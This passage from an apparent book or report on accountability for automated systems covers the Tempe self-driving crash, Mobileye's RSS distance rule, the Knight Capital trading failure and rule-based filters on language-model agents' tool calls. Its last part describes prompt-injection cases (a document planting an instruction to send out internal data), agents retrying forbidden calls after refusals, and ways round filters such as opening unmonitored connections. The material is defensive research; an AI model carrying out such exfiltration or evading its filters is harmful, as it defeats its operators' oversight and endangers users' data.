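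However, Elish's idea concerns people blamed for events they could barely influence, and this operator could have braked at any time. She had completed the route 73 times, knew the rules and was watching a programme, so it was reasonable to hold her responsible. The NTSB also divided responsibility widely, and its report has far more pages about the company and the regulators than about her.

The concept fits the criminal outcome better than the investigation. Several people made decisions that contributed to the death, but only the person in the driver's seat received a criminal sentence. A company can foresee that some operators will stop paying attention, so an operator's fault does not excuse a design that depends on attention. The record also doesn't name whoever approved the one-second suppression, so outsiders can't easily judge that person's share of the responsibility.

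### A driving rule that anyone can read

Uber's braking limits became public because someone died in the Tempe crash. Mobileye, an Intel-owned maker of driver-assistance systems, had already published a safety rule a few months earlier. The rule, called *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), appears in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017).

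They argue that test driving alone cannot establish safety. US road accidents kill about one person per million hours of driving. To demonstrate a rate a thousand times lower, a company would have to drive about 30 billion miles, and then start again after changing the planning software. A proof about a fixed rule removes the need for this driving, at least for the part of the system it covers.

No rule can guarantee that a car will never be in an accident, since a car boxed in by traffic cannot escape if its neighbours swerve into it. RSS aims instead to ensure that the car never causes one. It starts from five principles that resemble ordinary advice to drivers:

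1. Stay far enough back to avoid running into the car ahead.
2. Leave other drivers enough room when moving into their lane.
3. Do not insist on priority that other drivers have not yielded.
4. Take extra care where something may be hidden from view.
5. Prevent any crash you can, unless doing so would lead to a different one.

For the first principle, the authors derive a minimum distance between a car and the one ahead:

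*d* = *v*<sub>r</sub>ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v*<sub>r</sub> + ρ*a*)²/(2*b*<sub>min</sub>) − *v*<sub>f</sub>²/(2*b*<sub>max</sub>),

or zero if the result is negative. Here *v*<sub>r</sub> is the speed of the rear car and *v*<sub>f</sub> the speed of the front car. The response time ρ is how long the rear car may take to start braking, and *a* is the most it might accelerate in that time. After that, it brakes at a rate of at least *b*<sub>min</sub>. The hardest braking it has to expect from the front car is *b*<sub>max</sub>.

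The formula describes a bad but reasonable case. The front car brakes at the maximum expected rate, *b*<sub>max</sub>, and stops after *v*<sub>f</sub>²/(2*b*<sub>max</sub>). Meanwhile the rear car accelerates for the whole response time (the first two terms) and then brakes from its new speed (the third). The gap must cover the difference between the two stopping distances.

If the gap is positive at the start and after both cars have stopped, it was positive throughout. The front car brakes harder, so after the two cars reach the same speed, the front car is slower and the gap shrinks until both stop.

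Hasuo's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) uses this distance for the same kind of run-time assurance that the test aircraft used. When the distance is about to become unsafe, a backup controller takes over from the learned policy and brakes as the rule requires.

### Choosing the numbers

Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, about 45 mph. Let ρ be 0.5 seconds, *a* 3 m/s², *b*<sub>min</sub> 4 m/s² and *b*<sub>max</sub> 8 m/s². Then

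*d* = 10 + 0.4 + 57.8 − 25 ≈ 43 metres.

If the rear car is committed to braking at 6 m/s² instead of 4, the third term falls to 38.5 and the required distance to about 24 metres. The proof is valid for both braking rates. The shorter distance requires harder braking when something happens ahead, and it leaves less room if worn tyres or a wet road keep the car from reaching 6 m/s².

The choice also affects traffic. If every car is five metres long and keeps exactly the minimum distance, a lane carries about 1,500 cars an hour at the longer spacing and about 2,500 at the shorter one. A road authority, a taxi company and a nervous passenger might reasonably prefer different values, and there is no mathematical way to decide whose preference should prevail.

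Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues recognise this and argue that regulators should set the parameters. An infinite *b*<sub>max</sub> would assume that every car ahead could stop instantly, which in this example requires a gap of 68 metres and would block normal traffic. A lower value makes driving practical, but the guarantee fails if the car ahead brakes harder than that value. If it brakes at 9 m/s² instead of 8, the 43-metre gap is almost 3 metres too short in the worst case.

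*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), which translates RSS into a formal logic of obligations, points out that RSS permits assertive but not aggressive driving, and that the line between them depends on what a particular society accepts.

Uber's figures of 7 m/s², 5 m/s³ and one second were policy choices of the same kind, balancing unnecessary braking against delay when the danger was real. But Uber made them privately, and the people who would share the road with its cars could not see or dispute them.

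Publication has already led to corrections. An engineer at a car-parts company found a small error in the original derivation of the RSS distance and described it on LinkedIn. Braun (2018) then published a more detailed, corrected derivation in *Minimum safe distance*. Later, *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover to check that the rule prevents collisions along the direction of travel, and generated code from the checked model. Nobody outside Uber could have checked or corrected action suppression in this way before the crash.

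### What the RSS proof leaves out

Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios* claims that a car using RSS with any driving policy "will never cause an accident". This strong claim about the company's own rule depends on what "cause" means. Under RSS, a car that follows the rule is not responsible for a collision, because someone else must have broken an assumption.

Hasuo regards this as an advantage, since manufacturers currently face uncertain liability. But it could create another moral crumple zone. A driver who brakes at 9 m/s² to avoid a child has done nothing wrong, yet the maker of the car behind could point out that the driver exceeded *b*<sub>max</sub>. A regulator that sets the parameter therefore also influences who is blamed.

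The guarantee also covers only situations where someone has written and proved a rule. Hasuo notes that there are a huge number of these situations, and outside them the learned policy acts without the guarantee. For instance, the following-distance formula does not apply to a person crossing from the side.

Even a complete set of rules would need correct information. In Tempe, the software at one point reported a bicycle travelling along the next lane, and a perfect RSS filter given that report might not have braked. RSS could have helped because it allows for bad behaviour within limits instead of assuming the most likely path. But Uber's software kept discarding the positions a filter could have used to detect that the woman was moving sideways.

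Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat sensing errors separately from planning errors and want at least two independent subsystems to be able to detect any object. The Tempe car had a roughly similar second system, made by Volvo, but Uber had disabled it.

### IEEE 2846 and the UN recording rules

Published rules have begun to enter formal standards. IEEE 2846, which the engineering association IEEE published in 2022, lists assumptions about other road users that a developer's safety model must consider, such as how hard the car ahead may brake. The standard does not set the values, so a developer can follow it and still choose between something like 24 metres and 43 metres, though a reviewer at least knows which numbers to ask for.

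Two UN regulations require cars to record evidence. Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane without constant supervision by the driver. The car must record when the system is switched on or off, when it asks the driver to take over, when an emergency manoeuvre starts and ends, and when it detects a collision or a severe failure. Each entry must include the time and, where relevant, the reason, and the software version in use must be identifiable. Regulation No. 160 requires a recorder for speed, braking and similar data in the seconds around a crash.

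The United States is not a party to the agreement behind these regulations, so they would not have applied in Arizona. Such a record from the Tempe car would have shown that the automation was driving until the operator turned the wheel at the last instant. That would have protected her from the suggestion that she had been driving all along.

The records required by Regulation No. 157 would have revealed much less about the filter than Uber's own records did. The regulation requires an entry when an emergency manoeuvre starts, but in Tempe the software suppressed the manoeuvre, so there would have been nothing to enter. The regulation does not require a record of classifications, predicted paths or braking that the software planned and then withheld. The NTSB learned about those because Uber had recorded them for its own development work.

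## Pre-trade controls and the Knight Capital failure

Carmakers can choose whether to follow IEEE 2846, but since 2011 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, has required stockbrokers to run automated checks on orders before they reach an exchange. Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule, also specifies who must control, review and sign for the checks.

The SEC wrote the rule because it was worried about fast trading programs, human errors and customers who traded in a broker's name without supervision, not about learned policies. But SEC staff confirmed in *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) that the rule covers all orders, whether a trader types them or a computer generates them, so orders from a learned policy have to pass the same checks. The staff allow manual checks only when people handle the whole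 trade by hand, for example on a paper ticket on the exchange floor.

### Trading without a filter

Investors such as hedge funds usually reach an exchange through a broker, and their orders carry the broker's identifier. By 2009, some brokers let customers send orders straight to the exchange under that identifier, with no checks. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), which introduced the market access rule, cites an estimate that this "naked" access accounted for 38 percent of average daily trading in US stocks. The broker was legally responsible for all of these trades but might not know about them or be able to stop them.

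The SEC illustrated the danger with the example of a faulty program that places 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices for two minutes, it sends 120,000 orders worth $720 million. A person watching a screen might take that long just to work out what was happening, so the rule requires checks before the trade and in effect bans naked access.

### What a broker must do

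The text of the rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), begins with limits on money. A broker must set a credit threshold for each customer and a capital threshold for its own trading, and reject any order that would exceed them. Like the daily cap on the payments assistant, this requires a running total. In a simple version, the filter accepts a new order of value *v* only if

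*E* + *O* + *v* ≤ *C*,

where *E* is the exposure from completed trades, *O* the exposure from orders still waiting in the market and *C* the threshold. The rule does not set *C*. According to SEC staff, a broker should be able to show why it chose a number, how that number meaningfully limits its exposure and how it checks that the number remains appropriate.

The broker must also reject erroneous orders, meaning those that have a price or size outside set limits or look like duplicates. It must apply these limits to single orders or to orders over a short period. Checking orders over a period matters because a faulty program can send thousands that each look normal. Other checks enforce legal requirements, such as a ban on a particular customer trading a particular stock.

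These controls must be under the broker's *direct and exclusive control*. SEC staff interpret this to mean that the broker can monitor the controls directly and that only the broker can adjust them in real time. A broker may use software from an exchange or a vendor, but it must investigate how the software works instead of trusting the supplier's assurances. The supplier must also be independent of the customer whose orders the software checks. As a narrow exception, a broker may assign some of the legal checks by written contract to a customer that is itself a registered broker, but the first broker keeps overall responsibility.

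Several companies can contribute to a filter, but the broker cannot pass the blame to them, which partly answers Bovens's problem of many hands.

A broker must also keep a written description of its controls and a copy of its supervisory procedures. At least once a year, it must follow written procedures to review whether the controls work, and document the review. It must promptly address any problems. Every year, its chief executive must certify that the controls and procedures comply with the rule and that the review took place.

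The rule requires controls that are "reasonably designed", so a single bad order that gets through does not prove a violation. It also does not require a log of each rejected order, which a reviewer would need to find orders that were blocked by mistake.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a brokerage in New Jersey that accounted for about 10 percent of trading in US-listed shares. One of its systems, SMARS, received large "parent" orders and split them into smaller "child" orders, which it sent to the market. SMARS was conventional software, so its failure is evidence about filters and the people who run them, not about learned policies. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure back nine years:

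1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a SMARS function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers.
2. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that told Power Peg when a parent order was complete. It did not test whether Power Peg still worked.
3. From 27 July 2012 Knight installed new code on the eight SMARS servers for a New York Stock Exchange programme. The new code reused a yes-or-no setting that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician missed one server, and Knight had no written procedure requiring anyone to check the installation.
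4. On 1 August orders arrived with the setting switched on. Seven servers handled them correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter and kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete.

In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced more than 4 million trades covering 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks (a long position) and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not have in the other 74 (a short position). It lost over $460 million on these positions.

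Knight's trading also changed the prices other investors got, making them worse for some and better for others. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half the trading while the price moved by more than 10 percent.

Between 8:01 that morning and the market open at 9:30, one of Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. The emails were useful evidence for investigators, but they provided no oversight because nobody had the job of acting on them.

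After the market opened, senior staff used PMON, Knight's main risk-monitoring tool, and saw that a large position was building up. The tool did not display the limits, so the person watching had to know them. It sent no automatic alerts about exposure, and its figures lagged when trading was heavy.

Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. Its technicians looked for the cause while SMARS kept trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. Reverting to an earlier version is often a sensible response to a software fault, but incoming orders still carried the setting that activated the old code, so those servers began running Power Peg as well.

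### Checks in the wrong place

Knight had filters in its customer interface, its order-management system and other systems that checked orders before they reached SMARS. But this fault arose inside SMARS, and Knight had no adequate check on the orders SMARS sent out.

The SEC gives as an example a control that compares the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. Such a control could be very simple. If a parent order is for *q* shares, *f* of them have been bought, *o* are in child orders still waiting in the market and the next child order is for *n*, the filter would allow it only if

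*f* + *o* + *n* ≤ *q*.

For a parent order of 1,000 shares with 600 bought and 300 waiting to be filled, the filter would allow a next child order of at most 100. The filter needs its own count because Power Peg's count had failed. Another part of Knight's system detected that the parent orders were complete but did not pass this information to SMARS.

One control did limit the prices of child orders. Knight could not buy at more than 9.5 percent above the best offer, or sell at more than 9.5 percent below the best bid, as those prices stood when SMARS received the parent order. The control could not detect that Knight was repeatedly buying the same shares at ordinary prices. It also did not cover orders that arrived before the market opened and were meant for the opening auction, and all 212 of the orders involved were of this kind.

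Knight had also set a limit that should have revealed the problem almost at once. The unwanted shares went into an internal account, the 33 Account, which had a position limit of $2 million. Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second over the 45 minutes. But Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders, so it had no effect on SMARS. The account also held positions from several other sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from.

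If ordinary business sometimes pushed the 33 Account above its $2 million limit, an automatic block at that level would have stopped legitimate trading. The block would also have needed to measure gross exposure, the sum of long and short positions, as the account's limit did. Knight's long and short positions totaled $6.65 billion, but the difference between them was only $350 million, so a firm-wide threshold based on the difference would have missed about 95 percent of the exposure.

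### How Knight's reviews missed the gap

Rule 15c3-5 had applied to Knight for more than a year by then. Knight's compliance department had assessed the firm's controls before the rule took effect and found them sufficient. According to the SEC, the department mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. It did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned, or that PMON could not block an order.

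A review of this kind can find a broken control but not a missing one. Even if every control on Knight's list worked perfectly, nothing on it covered the output of SMARS. To find that gap, the reviewers would have had to start from possible accidents and ask which control would stop each one.

Knight's written description of its controls was also incomplete. At first it left out a trading group that generated much of Knight's business. It also omitted another desk until July 2012, although that desk had made erroneous trades in the preceding months. Reviewers had to spend considerable time correcting the description before they could evaluate any controls. They also disagreed about whether some of the written procedures required them to evaluate controls or only to confirm that controls existed.

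An earlier accident could have prompted a wider review. In October 2011 Knight tested its disaster recovery over a weekend, and one desk mistakenly kept using the test data when trading began on Monday. Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. It changed that desk's system and added an item to a checklist, but did not ask whether other systems could send erroneous orders. The SEC criticised Knight for preventing only the exact problem that had occurred.

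In March 2012 Knight's chief executive signed the annual certification, in which the rule required him to certify that the firm's controls and procedures complied. The document instead stated that Knight had "processes" to comply, which could be true of a firm with inadequate controls. The SEC accepted that this was an unintentional drafting error and that the chief executive believed he was certifying compliance. Eight senior employees had signed supporting certifications with a similar error, and they also believed that Knight complied.

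Better wording in the statement the chief executive signed would not have prevented the accident. He would still have signed in good faith, and the statement would have been false, because the reviews he relied on had not considered the relevant danger. The nine signatures added little assurance because they all relied on the same incomplete work.

### The penalty and the consultant

On 16 October 2013 Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings. The case was the first enforcement action under the market access rule, according to the SEC (2013). The penalty was less than 3 percent of what Knight had already lost, so it probably gave the firm little extra reason to avoid another accident.

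The settlement's conditions may have mattered more. Knight had to hire an independent consultant to review its software development, order routers and incident response plans. The consultant also had to examine whether Knight's capital thresholds automatically blocked orders. If Knight and the consultant could not agree on a recommendation, Knight had to accept it. Knight could not dismiss the consultant without approval from the SEC's staff, and the consultant could not take other work from Knight for two years afterwards. After Knight made the changes, the consultant had to certify the new controls and then return to check how Knight was using them.

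This arrangement comes close to Bovens's full definition of accountability. Knight had to give access to its files and staff to someone it could not control, who reported to a regulator with the power to impose consequences. But the arrangement began only after the loss. In an ordinary year, the broker itself designs the controls, chooses the thresholds, conducts the review and signs the certificate. The broker's exclusive control over the filter keeps customers from weakening it, but doesn't protect against the broker's own neglect.

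### The first case against a chief executive

The order against Knight imposed no penalty on its chief executive. In December 2016 the SEC (2016) announced its first charges against a broker's chief executive over the certification duty, in a case against Paul Davis of Wilson-Davis & Co. in Utah.

The SEC's *In the Matter of Byron B. Barkley and Paul N. Davis* (2016) describes a firm whose manual described controls to reject orders that exceeded its capital thresholds or appeared erroneous. The firm had no such controls for traders who used its own money. Its order-entry system alerted a trader to any single order above 9,999 shares but did not block it. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Wilson-Davis & Company, Inc* (2017), the limit on each trader's total exposure was an undocumented guideline that the firm's principals adjusted from time to time.

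The firm's annual checklist included an item for testing these controls. An assistant to Byron Barkley, the head trader, signed it for three years without testing them on this group's trading. Barkley was responsible for them, and his pay depended partly on the profits of the traders the controls were supposed to limit.

The certifications Davis signed in 2012, 2013 and 2014 all referred to "processes", as Knight's had. He signed the last one after the SEC had publicly rejected that wording in the Knight case. The SEC also found that he was not familiar with Rule 15c3-5, did not know who at the firm was responsible for complying with it and did not make reasonable inquiries about the annual review. Davis paid a $25,000 penalty. Barkley paid $50,000 and gave up profits from improper short sales. Both settled without admitting or denying the findings, apart from a provision about bankruptcy.

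Penalties of this size are unlikely to frighten the head of a large bank, but the case established that a chief executive can be personally liable for signing without asking questions. An SEC examination of the firm, rather than a disaster, led to the investigation.

### What FINRA still finds

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that supervises US brokers, reports each year on the problems its oversight uncovers. More than a decade after Knight's failure, *Market Access Rule*, a chapter of the 2025 report, still describes firms that had not set capital thresholds or controls against duplicate orders for some trading venues. Other firms had set limits that were too loose for their type of business or could not show why their limits were reasonable.

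In 2025 FINRA described brokers that let an alternative trading system (a trading venue that is not a registered exchange) set the financial limits on their bond and other fixed-income orders. The 2026 edition of FINRA's *Market Access Rule* extends the finding to exchanges and no longer restricts it to fixed income. A venue's limit may suit the average customer, but the venue does not know how much a particular broker can afford to lose, and it may earn more when more orders go through.

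Both editions also report annual reviews with no list of the systems, controls and thresholds the firm had reviewed. Knight's reviewers had at least compiled one. Without such a list, a later reviewer cannot tell whether the firm found a control adequate or never examined it.

Several other findings concern ways around a filter that works:

- Some firms excluded certain types of order from their price controls. The 2026 edition adds orders from market makers to its examples.
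- Some raised a limit during the day without requiring approval, recording a reason or making sure that the old limit returned afterwards.
- Some ran separate controls for different venues and did not add up the results. A customer with a $10 million limit at each of three venues could then take on $30 million without exceeding any of them.

FINRA also describes better practice. A *hard block* stops an order outright, while a *soft block* holds it until an employee decides whether to release it. Firms with good procedures tell employees how to make that decision and require them to record their reasons, which a supervisor reviews separately. These records would also help a firm find its false blocks.

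The two lists show that examiners continue to find basic failures in an industry where filters have been compulsory since 2011. FINRA does not report how many firms had each problem, so readers cannot tell from the lists whether compliance is improving. The number of accidents the rule has prevented is also hard to measure, because a blocked order never reaches the market and brokers do not have to publish how many they block.

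### What would carry over to learned agents

The most useful lesson from Knight for learned agents is that the filter has to come after the last component that can change or multiply an action. A company that checks the instructions it gives an agent, but not the actions the agent then takes, has put its controls where Knight put them. The filter also needs its own running total, as the daily payment cap does.

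The requirement of direct and exclusive control would also apply to learned agents' filters. A broker may not let customers adjust the checks on their own orders. Likewise, neither an agent nor a sales team that wants it to work faster should be able to edit the agent's limits. A company could still buy its filter from a vendor, provided it understood what the filter did and accepted responsibility for it.

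Knight's attempt to fix SMARS shows the risk of responding to a misbehaving agent by restoring the previous model, which may no longer suit the tools and settings around it. Disconnecting the agent first is safer where it can simply stop, as a trading program or a payments assistant usually can. Operators have to decide before an emergency who may disconnect the agent and at what point.

Other parts of the regime depend on features of stock trading. Every order has a price and a quantity, so a few numerical limits cover a large share of what can go wrong. An email that reveals a patient's diagnosis has no comparable numbers to limit. Orders also have to reach an exchange under the identifier of a broker that the SEC can inspect and punish. An agent with a web browser and a company's passwords can act through hundreds of services, and no single licensed firm controls its access to all of them.

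## Rule checks on the tool calls of language-model agents

A broker can check every order because each one passes through its systems on the way to the exchange. For an agent built on a language model, the closest equivalent is the tool call. The model only produces text, and nothing happens in the outside world until another program reads that text and runs the function it names. Developers can put a filter in that program, and most such filters work in much the same way:

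1. The agent proposes a call, such as a transfer of $100 to Bob.
2. The program that runs the tools holds the call and passes its name and arguments to the filter.
3. The filter collects the other facts its rules need, such as earlier transfers or the user's identity.
4. The filter evaluates the rules.
5. The program runs the call, refuses it, runs an altered version or asks a person.
6. The agent receives either the tool's result or a refusal, and proposes its next step.

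Steps 2 to 5 do not use the agent's model, so an instruction hidden in an email can change what the agent proposes but not how a coded rule checks the proposal.

### A rule in AgentSpec

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a small language for writing these rules. In their example, Bob is the user's son and often receives money. But the user may also know another Bob, so a rule asks for confirmation before any transfer outside the family:

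```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The trigger is the event that activates the rule. The check is a predicate, and the exclamation mark means "not". A rule with several predicates takes effect only if all of them are true. The last instruction makes the program pause and ask the user.

Anyone can read this rule, but its result depends mostly on is_to_family_member, a Python function that somebody has to write. If the function compares only first names, the other Bob gets the money without a question. A reviewer therefore has to read the predicates as well as the rules.

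AgentSpec can also stop the agent, run a fixed action or prompt the model to examine its own plan. The last option is the weakest because it returns the decision to the learned policy that the rule is supposed to limit.

Wang and colleagues tested a coding agent with 30 risky requests in each of 25 categories, and report that their rules caught over 90 percent of the unsafe programs. By their counts, the rules stopped 333 programs for inspection, and the researchers themselves judged 58 of these harmless. In a simulated household, the rules prevented every hazardous task, while the share of safe tasks the agent completed fell from 58.6 to 54.3 percent. But the researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks they were testing, so the results are good evidence that the rule language can express such checks and much weaker evidence that its users will think of the right ones.

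### Tracking where data came from

Some tool calls look harmless until one knows what led to them. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that must summarise a supplier's document and email the summary to the user. The document contains an instruction to send internal data to an outside address. The agent reads the document, opens a sensitive file and proposes an email. Sending email is part of its job, so a rule that checks only the name of the tool would have to block all email or allow all of it.

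Their system, FORGE, keeps a graph of the agent's history. Each message, tool call and result is a point in the graph, and an arrow connects it to every later event that it may have influenced. The rules are in Datalog, a language for querying databases. This one blocks the email:

```
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

One rule denies action *a* if the action sends something outside the organisation and depends on both untrusted input and sensitive data. Other rules pass these two labels from each event to the events that depend on it. An event is tainted if it is untrusted input or depends, directly or indirectly, on a tainted event.

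FORGE cannot determine which messages the model used, so it treats the model's output as dependent on every message in the history the model received. Once that history contains both the supplier's document and the sensitive file, the rule blocks any external email the agent proposes, even one that contains only "thank you". This is a false block if the specification forbids only real leaks, but avoiding it would require guessing which messages the model had used.

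The guarantee holds only if every relevant action passes through the filter before it takes effect and the graph records events and their connections faithfully. If the agent starts a program that opens its own network connection, for example, FORGE may not detect data sent over it.

Palumbo and colleagues tested two sets of rules on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which text planted in tool results is meant to redirect an agent. With GPT-4o as the agent, they ran 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacked ones five times for each defence. In every row of the table, the agent also received the user's request again after each batch of tool results.

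| Added defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 14.1% |
| A model picks the permitted tools in advance | 73.4% | 3.1% |
| FORGE with strict information-flow rules | 33.2% | 0.6% |
| FORGE with rules about individual arguments | 62.5% | 0.9% |

The strict rules forbid consequential calls once the agent has read untrusted content. The other FORGE rules check whether the user requested the action and where its target came from, so an agent can still pay a bill after reading a suspicious message. The two sets stopped almost the same share of attacks, but the second allowed nearly twice as many tasks. Someone choosing a filter should therefore examine the rules at least as closely as the engine that runs them.

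The list of permitted tools is also a serious alternative to FORGE. It let through more attacks but interfered less, so it could be the better choice for an agent that handles nothing very valuable. Some attacks counted as successes against FORGE were attempts it had blocked. Without them, the attackers' success rate falls to 0.3 percent under the strict rules and 0.2 percent under the others. The remaining attacks worked through the agent's final written reply, which FORGE did not check.

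### Which rules a filter can enforce exactly

A filter can exactly check two of the three rules for Ray's email-and-payments assistant. To check the daily cap, it needs the running total and a clock that the agent cannot change. To check that the agent stops after the user revokes access, it only needs to store whether the user has revoked it.

The third rule forbids sending personal information to anyone not on the approved list. Enforcing it also requires a fallible judge to recognise such information in a sentence like "the lady at number 14 got her results". Checking the list first limits that judgement to emails addressed to someone not on it.

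In his main theorem, Ray assumes that every predicate always gives the right answer, which sets aside the problem of judgement. He says a filter enforces a rule if it lets no violation through and never changes a compliant sequence of actions. He proves that a filter can do this exactly when the rule is a safety property and the filter's memory is good enough to recognise which histories still comply.

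A daily cap of $500 per recipient illustrates the condition about memory. On Monday a recipient has received $100, and on Tuesday the same recipient has received $350 and then $100. If the agent now proposes a payment of $200, the cap allows it on Monday but forbids it on Tuesday. A filter that stores only the last payment can't distinguish the two cases, because that payment was $100 on both days, so the filter needs to store the running total.

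A filter cannot enforce the rule "every payment is eventually confirmed" for a different reason, and more memory would not help. When the agent proposes a payment, the filter has to allow or block it without knowing whether a confirmation will follow. If it blocks the payment, it may block one that would have been confirmed. If it allows the payment and no confirmation ever comes, the rule is violated and the filter cannot take the money back.

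A filter that could hold the payment until the confirmation arrived would avoid this problem, unless the recipient confirms only after getting the money. The owner could instead forbid any new payment while an earlier one is unconfirmed. This rule is a safety property, and the filter can enforce it. The rule limits the damage to one payment but doesn't make the missing confirmation arrive.

Ray also considers whether a program can check, before a set of rules is used, if the rules could ever block anything. No program can do this in every case if the rules use two counters that can go up and down and can test whether a counter is at zero, but a program can if the counters only go up and each is compared only with fixed numbers. The daily cap and the revocation rule can both be checked this way, which is a good reason to keep rules simple even when the language permits more complex ones.

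### False blocks against missed violations

When a rule needs a fallible judge, somebody has to decide how suspicious an email must look before the filter blocks it. Suppose a classifier gives each email a score from 0 to 1. Out of 1,000 emails to people off the approved list, 50 contain personal information and 950 do not. With invented numbers, the choice might look like this:

| Block if the score is at least | Violations missed, of 50 | Harmless emails blocked, of 950 |
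|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 20 | 19 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 95 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 285 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 catches 12 more violations and blocks 76 more harmless emails, or about six for each additional violation caught. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.3 catches only six more violations and blocks another 190 harmless emails, or about 32 for each. A hospital might accept a tradeoff that a shop might not. The classifier cannot determine which tradeoff is acceptable, so an accountable owner should be able to say who chose the threshold and how they weighed missed violations against blocked harmless emails.

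Even at 0.5, more than two-thirds of the blocked emails are harmless, because violations are rare. If the filter sends these emails to a person instead of blocking them, that person will see mostly false alarms. The operator in Tempe shows how badly people can perform when watching for something that rarely happens.

Ray uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result from statistics, to show that for a given set of information, each miss rate has a lowest possible rate of false blocks. A committee of judges that all read the same text cannot do better than this limit, but a judge with extra information can. For example, a judge that also knew the email's text came entirely from a public brochure could let it through with more confidence.

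The chance of missing a violation also grows with repeated attempts. At the threshold of 0.3, the judge misses 4 percent of violations. If an agent makes ten forbidden attempts and the judge's errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or about 34 percent.

Ray tried to set thresholds with a statistical guarantee for 23 learned judges, using 132 short instructions, 35 of them malicious. To guarantee a miss rate of at most 5 percent, every judge had to block everything. This result is weak evidence about the judges' quality, because each calibration used only about half of the 35 malicious examples, too few to support that guarantee for any judge. A 10 percent target was possible, but with one of the better judges it meant blocking 78 percent of the harmless instructions. Judges that see complete tool calls and their context might do better. Most judges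 miss more violations when the violations are deliberately disguised, so error rates measured on ordinary traffic understate how often judges would miss an attacker's violations.

### What the agent does after a block

A table like the one above treats the emails as fixed, but an agent reacts to a refusal. Ray proves that this matters with two imaginary agents that behave identically when nothing is blocked. When a filter refuses their first call, one gives up and the other proposes a new violation. Records of unfiltered runs are therefore the same for both agents, even though the filter has to refuse more calls from the second.

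He then ran a real agent on AgentDojo with and without a filter, for 949 attacked episodes each. A strict filter cut successful attacks from 45 to 4, but it blocked 78 percent of all tool calls, and the agent's success rate on its intended tasks fell from 25.4 to 18.0 percent. A more lenient filter blocked 12 percent of calls and reduced task success only slightly, but 30 attacks still succeeded, and that decrease from 45 could be due to chance.

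In a paired comparison of 389 episodes, the lenient filter stopped 29 attacks that had succeeded without it, but 22 others succeeded only when it was on. The strict filter stopped 34, and 5 others succeeded only when it was on. The net reduction was therefore 7 successful attacks with the lenient filter and 29 with the strict one, although the two would look about equally good if we counted only the attacks they stopped.

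Agents can recover better from a refused call when the refusal message explains the rule and suggests what to do. *LeanGuard* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested this on τ²-bench, which simulates customer service at an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. It compared messages stating only that the call had not run with messages that gave the rule and a hint, such as to ask the customer for confirmation first. Across five models, messages with the rule and a hint reduced blocked calls from 983 to 719, because agents repeated the same mistake less often. The number of refused actions that agents later carried out properly rose from 34 to 48.

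That is a real but modest gain, since 48 is 9 percent of the actions refused in those runs. Many of the other refused actions had no permitted version, because the customer was not entitled to what the agent was trying to do. Overall task success was two percentage points higher with hints, which could be chance.

Hints can work very well when the agent only has to complete a missing step. In one FORGE test, agents in a drug-safety system needed approval for each new session with a government database. They made 40 unapproved requests in 15 trials without FORGE. With it, they received refusals, obtained approval and tried again, and they still answered correctly in all 15 trials. Trials took about eight seconds longer on average.

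A hint also tells the agent what would satisfy the rule, so the rule must require something the agent cannot fake. In LeanGuard, the agent cannot satisfy a confirmation rule by claiming that the customer agreed. The confirmation has to come through a separate channel, and it is valid for only one exact call and can be used only once.

The filter could also correct the call. If an account has spent $60 of a $100 budget and the agent proposes another $70, a program can suggest $40 instead. Sankar and colleagues built a search for such repairs that also proves the rules permit the new call. It succeeded for 88 of 252 calls that had failed because of their arguments, typically in two milliseconds. Most of these repairs sent a refund to the customer's original method of payment. The search ran after the experiments, so no agent received a repair. People must also define which changes respect the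 customer's wishes, since reducing the amount to $40 may not help a customer who needs a $70 item.

### Checks that raise task success

So far, filters have mostly made the agent somewhat less useful. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, found a case where they made it more useful. In the airline part of τ²-bench, the tools carry out any well-formed call. The rules about who may cancel a booking exist only in the agent's instructions, so the tool reports success even if the agent cancels a ticket it should not. In 78 percent of the failures they observed, the final database was wrong but no tool had raised an error.

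Four small checks, added in Python, run before the agent changes a booking. They read the airline's database and the proposed call, then either permit the call or reject it with a reason. One tests whether the booking qualifies for cancellation. The others cover baggage allowances, changes to the number of passengers, and changes to records the agent has not yet read.

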